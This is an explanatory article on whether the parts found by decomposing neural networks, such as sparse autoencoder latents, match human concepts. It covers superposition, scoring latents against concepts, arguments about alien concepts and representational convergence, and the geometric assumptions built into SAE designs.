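# Do the parts found by decomposing a neural network match human concepts?

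## What a decomposition is, and what a match with human concepts would be

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A network's developers choose its architecture and training procedure, and training then sets its millions or billions of numerical weights without anyone specifying what they are for. To find out, researchers split the network into smaller parts and attach a short description to each one, such as "fires on dog snouts" or "fires on Korean text". The descriptions name human categories, but this does not show that the network uses those categories. Some of the agreement between the parts and human categories could come from the method used to split the network, the data researchers ran through it, or the person or language model that wrote the descriptions.

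### Activations, neurons and features

While a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations. A neuron is one unit in a hidden layer and contributes one number to the list. Most current language models are transformers, networks that cut text into word-pieces and keep a running list of numbers for each word-piece. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Both read from the stream and add their results to it:

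new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is the sum of the word-piece's initial representation and everything that the layers up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). In a language model, "neuron" means one unit of an MLP layer, with a single activation for each word-piece.

A list of 512 activations is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, with each neuron as one axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why individual axes are more likely to be meaningful in some parts of a network than in others. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. This makes training more likely to align meaningful variables with single neurons. Nothing in the residual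 stream favours one axis over another. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same network with different axes.

Many MLP neurons do not appear to stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. Whether a neuron fits this description depends on people's judgment of which things are related. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by the researcher Nick Cammarata that the cat-and-car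 neuron detects a single shape that both objects share.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (variables it represents and uses) than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a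 pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers at about 0.31 of its strength on each neighbour, and the network has to tolerate or filter out this interference. Rare features are seldom active together, so the interference can do less harm than dropping features would. Under superposition, a neuron responds to many features because its axis overlaps with many feature directions.

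This picture assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the distance along that direction gives the feature's strength, and features present at the same time add together. The strong version of the hypothesis applies this claim to all features, and the weak version applies it to some. According to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the strong version is false for some models, but considerable practical success with directions supports the weak version.

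The evidence for superposition is stronger in toy networks than in large ones. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, and they note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues show why with a calculation involving a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different word-piece. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two options, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron that mixes two features therefore gives a lower loss without any superposition, and there are no purer directions behind it for any method to recover.

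Some definitions of "feature" settle in advance whether features match human concepts. Barez and colleagues use the word for any representation in the model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, so a match is guaranteed. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as human-understandable concepts present in the input, but decided against it because a network might learn something that people do not understand. They give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, learning an unfamiliar chemical structure. The match can be tested if "feature" instead means any variable that the network represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it.

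### The sparse autoencoder

A decomposition is any procedure that splits a network's activations, weights or computation into parts for separate study. The most common one of recent years is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units at a time. These units are called latents. A latent may or may not correspond to a feature. With x for a list of activations, the SAE computes

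f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

and training adjusts E, b, c and the d's to make the following quantity small, on average over a large collection of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The line for f is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset b, which centres the activations, and multiplies the result by the matrix E, which has one row for each of the m latents. Each row is a direction, and the product measures how far the centred activation extends along it. The offset c sets the threshold at which each latent switches on, and the ReLU sets everything below that threshold to zero, so each latent is either zero or positive.

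The line for x̂ describes the decoder. Each latent has a direction d, and the SAE rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active latents, each weighted by how active the latent is. This procedure applies the linear representation hypothesis. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, because superposition would require it. Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activations.

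In the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to reduce total activation. The penalty uses the sum of activations in place of a count of active latents because a count stays flat under small changes and gives training no slope to follow, as Barez and colleagues explain. The SAE could lower this sum without switching any latent off, by shrinking every f and lengthening every d to compensate, so designers hold each d at length 1. A later variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each input.

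No term in this loss involves human concepts or the network's output. Bricken and colleagues consider the omission of the output an advantage, because a latent's effect on the output can then serve as a separate check. It also means that a latent can reduce the loss by helping to reconstruct common activations with a small sparsity penalty, whether or not later layers use it.

Some newer methods split the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write a network's parameters as a sum of vectors, few of which matter for any one input. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for such a split: the pieces must add up to the original weights; removing any combination of inactive pieces must leave the output unchanged; each piece must be as simple as possible; and each input must activate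 as few pieces as possible. By 2026 researchers had applied this approach to a small language model with 28 million parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that the method assumes less about the form of the computation because every combination of pieces is itself a valid setting of the original network's parameters. Here too, none of the four requirements refers to human categories.

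### Where human concepts come in

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods into two approaches. In reverse engineering, the researcher decomposes the network into parts, describes the role of each part, and then validates the descriptions by testing their predictions. In concept-based interpretability, the researcher starts with a role, such as "detects stripes", and looks for the part that fills it.

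The standard tool of the concept-based approach is the probe. To look for stripes, one collects images with and without stripes, labels them, runs them through the network, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier is linear, its weights give a direction for "stripes". Because the human concept comes from the labels, a probe can find only concepts that someone already had in mind and could define well enough to label. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about stripes, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that it does not show that the network uses the information, or even that it uses the concept at all. They would use probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

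An SAE is trained without labels. Human concepts are applied only afterwards, when a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and describes what they seem to have in common. This makes reverse engineering the better place to look for a match that the researcher did not build in. People still influence the result by choosing the training data. In work that Sharkey and colleagues review, SAEs trained on general text lacked good latents for the refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them. Whoever describes a latent also brings their own expectations to the examples.

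A claim such as "the network has a latent for stripes" relies on both decomposing the network into parts and matching one of those parts to a human concept. Either step can succeed while the other fails.

A decomposition could find the right parts of a network even if people lacked the concepts to describe them. A small transformer trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) used a method built on Fourier transforms, whereas a person would add and carry. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as a case that researchers understood only in retrospect. Before then, someone with a perfect list of the network's parts would have had no ready description for them. Mathematics already had the relevant concept, but there is no guarantee that it always will.

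People can often produce a plausible description for a direction picked arbitrarily in activation space, so a good description is weak evidence that a part is real. A decomposition can also yield many latents that people can describe and still lose much of what the network does. When researchers at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues count this result among the method's main limitations.

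Researchers have not always separated decomposing a network from judging whether its parts match human concepts. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition: people can interpret when each part is active, people can interpret the part's effects in a consistent way, and the parts account for a significant share of what the layer does. The first two are about human understanding, which is reasonable if the aim is a usable tool. But researchers who select decompositions for being interpretable cannot then cite that interpretability as a discovery about networks.

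### Concepts as sets of inputs

Judging whether a part matches a concept requires describing both in the same terms. Zhang and colleagues propose treating a concept as a set, so the concept "stripes" is the set of all inputs that show stripes. A latent also defines a set, the inputs on which its activation is above zero. A match is then an overlap between the two sets. Philosophers would call this a class-nominalist view, as opposed to a Platonic one, on which the concept exists apart from its instances. The view is attractive because researchers already infer a latent's meaning from the examples that activate it.

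Take 1,000 images, of which 100 show stripes. A latent fires on 120 images, and 80 of those show stripes.

| | Stripes | No stripes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Latent silent | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall under the concept, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the latent fires, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 2 × 80/(120 + 100), or 0.73. It reaches 1 only when the latent fires on every instance of the concept and on nothing else.

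Simpler scores mislead. The latent is right on 940 of the 1,000 images, an accuracy of 94%, but a latent that never fires would be right on 900. Precision or recall alone can mislead too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the correct description is "pet". But "animal" scores just as well if we check only that the pictures that activate the neuron fit the description, and so does "dog" if we check only that the pictures that fit the description activate the neuron. (The paper uses the names precision and recall the other way round, which does not change F1.) Five of the 18 measures tested could reliably tell a correct description from one that was too generic or too specific, including F1 and intersection over union, which is the overlap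 divided by everything in either set. Showing people only the strongest examples, a very common procedure, could not reliably do this.

F1 also has limits. It counts only whether a latent is active, not how strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation, which uses the strengths, picked out the right description somewhat more reliably than F1 on neurons whose function was known in advance. There is also no natural threshold above which two sets "match". F1 measures fit only to the concept being tested, so a score of 0.73 for stripes could mean that the latent roughly tracks stripes or that it tracks something else. If the 40 extra images all show fences, barcodes or ploughed fields, the latent may fit "repeated parallel edges" almost perfectly.

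Whether a part matches a concept also depends on the inputs. If every striped image in the collection is a zebra, "stripes" and "zebra" are the same set, and no score can distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues therefore grade matches by strictness. A latent, or a group of latents that must fire together, detects a concept if it fires on every example of the concept, even if it also fires on other inputs. It separates the concept if it fires on no other input in the data. It approximates the concept if the fit holds, within some tolerance, over the whole space of possible activations, including regions where the data has no examples. Most published matches are attempts at separation on one dataset.

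Finally, the question could mean either whether each human concept has a matching latent or whether each latent has a matching human concept. If a test finds an excellent match for each of ten concepts in an SAE with 10,000 latents, we still don't know whether the other 9,990 latents match any human concept.

### Ways to miss

A latent can fail to match "stripes" in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

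- It can be too broad. A latent that fires on all 100 striped images and on 300 others has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. Zhang and colleagues found a subtle form of this in 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter of the alphabet they took the most selective latent that still fired on at least 70% of the word-pieces starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents coincided with their letter. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it tracked something like "a b near the start".
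- It can be too narrow. A latent that fires on 30 zebras and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.46.
- The concept can lie across several parts. If one latent takes the zebras, another the striped shirts and a third the flags, each scores poorly and the three together score perfectly. SAEs often divide or hollow out broad concepts like this, under the names feature splitting and absorption. Geometry can force a related case. A latent in a standard SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept whose inputs sit in the middle of others. In an artificial example of that kind, Zhang and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.405 with one latent and 0.887 with seven that had to fire together.
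- The sets can match while the network makes no use of the part. F1 depends only on when a latent fires, and a latent with an F1 of 1 might have no effect on any output. Finding out takes an intervention, such as ablation, which means switching the part off and seeing what changes.
- There may be no human counterpart. The latent fires consistently, the network uses it, and its best F1 against every concept on the list is low. It could be a jumble, or it could be a machine concept, a distinction that the network draws and people do not. Barez and colleagues define "concept" so as to allow for this: a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. If nobody can translate it in practice, it is an alien concept.

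A missing counterpart is the hardest of these to establish, because no list of concepts is complete. Oikarinen and colleagues count any text as a possible concept, including combinations such as "water OR river". With enough ORs, some description will fit any finite set. For example, a list of the 120 images on which the latent fires would have an F1 of 1, but it wouldn't be a human concept, because people couldn't apply it to new images.

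## Arguments about whether a network's concepts must be human ones

No list of human concepts is complete, so researchers on both sides have argued from general facts about how networks learn and how many distinctions networks could draw.

### The alien-concept conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the concepts a machine has with the concepts understood by the person interpreting it. If the machine has concepts that the person doesn't understand, people may be able to learn some of them with effort or a good explanation. The rest are the alien concepts.

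The conjecture is that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate it as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence (the strong version) or most of it (the weak version), given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. They model the principle on computational universality, the idea that any Turing machine can simulate any other. Perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define that class or argue that either version is true.

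Interpretability depends on some version of the conjecture because even a perfect decomposition would explain little if people could not understand most of the parts that drive the network. How strong a version it needs depends on the purpose. Finding one familiar concept, such as refusal, requires only that the network have that concept, but certifying that a network contains nothing dangerous requires something close to the strong version, since a single alien concept could be the dangerous one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also points out that a model explaining its reasoning in words might substitute the nearest human concept for the one it used, which would make its explanation unfaithful.

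According to *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), slight differences in meaning between a network's concepts and human ones are unlikely to disrupt communication much, and the two may not need to agree everywhere. For example, two people can talk about furniture even if they disagree about whether a bar stool is a chair.

The set of human concepts also changes. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and hunters 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody now understands. So a machine concept that no one has today is not necessarily beyond human understanding. The conjecture is about what people could come to understand, which makes it much harder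 to refute than a claim about the concepts they have now.

### From human tasks to human concepts

Freiesleben finds the following argument behind much of the research on concepts in networks:

1. Networks perform tasks that only people could perform before, such as writing human-like text.
2. People rely on concepts to perform these tasks.
3. To perform the same tasks, networks must have developed the same concepts.

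The first two steps are fairly safe, but the third does not follow from them. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could use the shapes that define the two classes, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could instead use a fine texture typical of sweaters, which people ignore, or a background colour that happens to appear with shoes in one dataset. All four strategies might give the same answers on that dataset.

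Freiesleben takes transfer learning as evidence against the idea that networks learn only accidental cues like the background colour. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, and this works well even with little new data, so those parts must capture regularities that hold beyond the original dataset. People may not use the same regularities, so for evidence of human concepts Freiesleben turns to testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Like a probe, TCAV finds a direction for a labelled concept, but it then checks whether moving activations along that direction changes the network's predictions. It showed, for example, that an image classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. This is good evidence that networks use some human concepts, or similar ones. But TCAV, like a probe, can find only concepts that people already have, and it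 can confuse "basketball" with "orange" if basketballs are the only orange objects in the examples.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give a reason to doubt that a network must learn human concepts. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate with one another, but training doesn't require a network to communicate. A network can also do simple classification with shortcuts instead of human concepts.

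This objection is weaker for language models. They learn to predict text that people wrote to communicate, so the regularities they have to capture include human distinctions. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, a paper about concepts that people lack, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) still expect substantial overlap between a model's concepts and human ones, because developers train language models mostly on human writing and then adjust them using human instructions, preferences and evaluations. This is a reason to expect many human concepts in a model, but it does not imply that all of the model's concepts are human. Predicting text may also require intermediate quantities that no writer had in mind, and the training objective does not penalise a model for using them.

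### Agreement between networks

Another reason to expect overlap is that networks and people model the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Pictures and sentences are both produced by the same underlying events, so a network that models either kind of data well enough should end up modelling the events. Huh and colleagues suggested several reasons for this convergence, including that fewer representations work for every task as tasks are added, and that a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.

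Huh and colleagues' main test compares vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they list the ten other images closest to it in the vision model's activations, and for its caption, the ten other captions closest to it in the language model's activations. The score is the average share of items that the two lists have in common. They found that better language models scored higher. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more alike.

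The scores are well above chance but low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, report 0.135 for one such pair on 1,024 images and captions, which means the two models shared 13.5% of their neighbours. Chance would give about 1%.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of inputs at once. One of them, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes each network's table of similarities between all pairs of inputs, centres it, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two tables. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that network size inflates such scores. The CKA score of two unrelated networks rises with the number of activations per layer relative to the number of inputs. Depth inflates the reported score further, because researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, and two 24-layer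 networks have 576 pairs.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recomputed the best score many times. This gives a threshold t that chance rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

calibrated score = (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

where s is the original score. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are near which, but not on the distances between them or on a common overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

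Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, but in a large one it may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. Agreement held steady when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the collection's size. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the contents of each differently.

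It is unsettled whether models also converge globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. The trees generally overlapped more as model capacity grew, even after calibration, which suggested agreement beyond local neighbourhoods. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so the result mostly repeats the local one. Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. They argue that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how calibration treats the maximum over layers. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction.

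Whichever side of this dispute is right, agreement between networks does not show that their concepts are human ones. Pierucci and colleagues note that two networks could converge on a distinction that people have no adequate description for. If a common world pushes networks towards the same useful distinctions, it will do so whether or not people have drawn them.

The measures also don't show whether two networks have the same parts. Rotating one network's activation space changes what each axis represents but leaves every distance and every neighbour unchanged, so the scores stay the same. Two networks could therefore get a perfect similarity score without having any matching neurons.

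*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures cannot solve the disjunction problem, an old philosophical puzzle about what determines a representation's content. Suppose an animal enters the same internal state when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state could represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Finding the same state in a second animal would not show which of these it represents. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that representations could not converge to a probability distribution over events because such a distribution is not itself a representation.

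The comparison of vision and language models gives some indirect support to the idea that networks' concepts overlap with people's. One model learned from images alone and the other from human writing, yet their broad categories match. Some of the broad categories in human writing can therefore apparently be learned without it. However, people chose which photographs to take and upload. The evidence also does not extend to finer distinctions, where the models differ.

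### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a network misclassifies it. In the best-known case, noise too faint for a person to notice makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a stop sign with stickers that cause a network to read it as a yield sign. It also quotes an early worry that such networks had built only "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data".

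Freiesleben argues that adversarial attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all and only human concepts. Adding noise to a picture of a panda can change the network's answer even though every feature a person would use to recognise the panda is still there, so something other than those features must be contributing to the answer.

Freiesleben cites a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on features that people do not use, such as the texture typical of sweaters. These features are real regularities in the world, and they reliably predict the right label on ordinary images, including images from outside the training set. This makes it hard to explain such errors in general by saying that the network has the concept of a panda and merely misapplies it. In favor of that explanation, some attacks use inputs unlike anything in the training data, where a network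 has to extrapolate, and people also make mistakes in strange conditions.

The argument therefore shows that networks, or at least image classifiers, use distinctions that people do not use, but not that any of these distinctions are beyond human understanding. Anyone can understand "sweater-like texture", even if nobody uses it to sort clothes. Freiesleben leaves open whether people could understand all such features. Some adversarial failures may also not require an unfamiliar feature. Freiesleben observes that a person would give the panda's shape more weight than a gibbon-like texture, and the network does not. A network with exactly our concepts of shape and texture could make the same mistake by weighting them differently.

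Freiesleben also speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do. That may well be right, but adversarial examples cannot establish it, because they show that a network relies on something unfamiliar but not how many such things there are.

### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues claim that a language model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They support this partly with a mathematical argument about how many distinctions are possible.

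1. At any point in its computation, a network is in some state, a list of activations. Let Z be the set of all possible states.
2. A property of these states is a subset of Z, the states that have the property. The set of all properties is therefore the set of all subsets of Z.
3. If activations can take any real value, Z is infinite. By Cantor's theorem a set always has more subsets than members, so there are uncountably many properties: no infinite list could include them all.
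4. A description, whether in words, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. All such strings would fit on one infinite list.
5. So there are properties that no finite description picks out.

The reasoning is valid, but real networks store numbers with finite precision, so Z is finite. If Z has N members, there are 2ᴺ properties, and each can be described by listing the members that have it. The difficulty is that these descriptions can be very long. For example, 20 neurons that are each either on or off have about a million possible states, and a typical property of those states takes about a million bits to specify, or some 130,000 characters of text.

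Most of these properties are arbitrary divisions of the space of states, and no network tracks or uses them. Pierucci and colleagues do not claim to have proved that concepts beyond human reach exist, and they grant that it is an empirical question whether a trained network uses any property without a human counterpart.

In fact, every distinction that a real network draws has a finite description, which consists of the network's weights, the code that runs them and the rule for reading off the distinction. Step 4 counts code as description, so nothing that a real network computes falls into the gap described in step 5. The finite version of the argument has much the same problem. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters fits into 16 billion bits, but describing a typical property of a layer with 512 activations of 16 bits each would take 2⁸¹⁹² bits, a number with more than 2,400 digits.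 Everything a trained network does is therefore far simpler than the typical property that the argument counts.

A complete description of a network may still be too complicated for people. A file of weights is a complete description, but no one can read it, so the important question is whether there is a shorter one that someone could understand and use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who regard explanation as a kind of compression, similarly note that a zip file is shorter than the original but does not obviously help anyone understand it. Counting properties does not show whether a usable description exists. A pendulum also has uncountably many properties, if every set of its possible positions counts as one, but a short equation describes its motion.

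A better argument in the same paper is that researchers search in ways that favor human concepts. Probes and TCAV start from human concepts, and even when a method needs no labels, researchers commonly judge its results by whether they can label them coherently. The familiar concepts found so far are therefore a biased sample, and they do not show that networks contain little else. This weakens a common reason for optimism but is not evidence of alien concepts, and the paper's examples of those are hypothetical. The paper proposes looking first for parts with stable effects and asking later what they mean.

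### Knowledge that no part stands for

All these arguments assume that a network represents its concepts somewhere inside it. But some of what a network "knows" may be tacit, meaning that the network behaves as if it knew something although no part of it represents that knowledge. The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*.

A system might always move a chess knight legally without any of its mechanisms or activations representing the rule for knights. A stored rule does nothing until something applies it, and if applying it required another stored rule, there would be no end to the rules. At some point the system must act correctly without consulting a rule, and a collection of small mechanisms might produce legal knight moves in this way.

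AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a network with a search through possible continuations, is a clearer example of how there can be good reasons for what a system does that the system doesn't represent. Suppose it chooses a move because that move led to better results on average across thousands of lines of play. Some variable must record the choice, but there may be no variable for the reason, which is spread over the whole search. The example shows only that this is possible, since there is no particular evidence that a language model carries out a search of this size while producing a single word-piece.

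Even if some of a network's knowledge is tacit, a decomposition could still find parts that represent the inputs and results of the process that uses it. A latent that fires on Arabic text shows that the network has detected the language, but not how. Checking for Arabic letters, for example, would be a very different mechanism from responding to grammar.

A decomposition could also find intermediate variables that make sense only within a procedure. Many computer programs, for example, use a counter to record how many times they have repeated a step. If a network had a part like this, the texts that activated it might have nothing in common, and someone who looked only at those texts would probably call it a jumble, even though every programmer has the concept of a counter. A part can thus seem to lack a human counterpart because the describer looked for its meaning in the input instead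 of the computation. Methods that split a network's weights might do better because they are designed to find mechanisms, but they could also return hundreds of small adjustments that together produce legal knight moves in chess and mean nothing individually.

The objection does not apply to all of a network's knowledge. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a single direction from a model's activations substantially reduced its refusals, so at least some important behaviour depends on something explicit. Tacit knowledge is also hard to test for, because a search that finds no part for an ability may simply have missed it.

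Tacit knowledge exposes a limit of the alien-concept conjecture. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the network mistake an input for one with the property. Tacit knowledge may not involve any activations that meet these conditions, in which case it would belong to neither the human nor the alien concepts. People might therefore be unable to explain some of what a network does even if every concept it represents is familiar. A bacterium has many separate reactions that together keep it alive, though nothing inside it represents survival. If a network pursued a goal in the same way, a search for the part that represents the goal would find nothing.

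## What each method assumes, and whether repeated decompositions agree

A decomposition can miss a concept even when the network represents it, because the method's form limits which sets of activations a single latent can pick out.

### Flat boundaries and wedges

Each SAE latent fires on some region of activation space, and the encoder determines what shape that region can have. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the shapes for three common types of SAE in *Projecting Assumptions*. In a ReLU SAE, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true in a JumpReLU SAE, where each latent's activation is set to zero below a learned threshold. Both types therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. In a Top-K SAE, a latent fires only if it is among the k most active for an input, so its region depends on the other latents and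 consists of wedges spreading out from the centre. This type assumes that different concepts lie in different directions.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and form five tight clusters of equal size, one for each concept. The plus sign marks the origin.

```
                    C

    E       +   A       B

                    D
```

Cluster A is at (1, 0), B at (3, 0), C at (2, 2), D at (2, −2) and E at (−2, 0). A ReLU latent can isolate B with a vertical boundary just to the right of C and D, and other straight boundaries can isolate each of C, D and E. No straight boundary can isolate A, because A lies inside the triangle formed by C, D and E. Any line with A on the firing side also has at least one of those three on that side. The best latent for A fires on A and one other cluster, such as E, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

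In a Top-K SAE with k = 1 and no offsets, only the latent with the highest score is active. Moving a point directly away from the origin raises all its positive scores in proportion, so which latent is active depends only on the point's direction. This SAE can separate A from C, D and E, but not from B, which lies further out in the same direction. Its latent for A has the same F1 as the ReLU latent, 0.67, but it combines A with B, whereas the ReLU latent combined A with E. If A were mild annoyance and B were rage, the Top-K latent would appear to represent anger, while the ReLU latent would appear to mix unrelated concepts.

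Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial two-dimensional clusters of this kind. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 for a concept that a flat boundary could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 for a concept that a flat boundary could not separate. The Top-K SAE scored moderately on both.

Top-K SAEs also use the same number of latents, k, for every input, although some concepts vary along more dimensions than others. In a second experiment, five artificial concepts varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The Top-K SAE explained at least 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for concepts with more dimensions.

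Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two limitations. Each of its latents has a location in activation space and fires on inputs that are close to that location compared with the other latents' locations. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both of the two-dimensional concepts. Some of its latents also perfectly matched parts of speech in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, and some image classes, such as French horns, in a vision model. But SpaDE assumes that concepts lie some distance apart, and it can split one concept into several pieces. All these tests also used concepts that exclude one another, whereas a sentence can be sarcastic, legal and French at once.

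### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts form a scale or a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in the day, year, colour, age or temperature they mentioned, and plotted the activations from one layer. The days of the week formed a loop, and the colours formed a bowl-like surface with hue running around it. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the arrangement affects what the model does.

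An SAE can capture such a shape globally or in local pieces. In global capture, the same few latents reconstruct every point. A loop that lies in a plane needs only two or three latents, which act as coordinates and combine in different proportions for each day, and none of them stands for a particular day. In local capture, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the loop. Seven latents might divide it into Monday, Tuesday and so on. Each would match a human concept, but none would show that Sunday is next to Monday. Whether an SAE has a latent for "Monday" depends partly on how many latents it uses for the loop.

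Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Several latents covered each stretch of a shape, and reconstructing the shape took many more latents than it had dimensions. Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit of a year, each firing on every tenth year, and others for the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, gives the example of temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the scale, and one for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels may be accurate, but neither shows that the network represents temperature as a scale.

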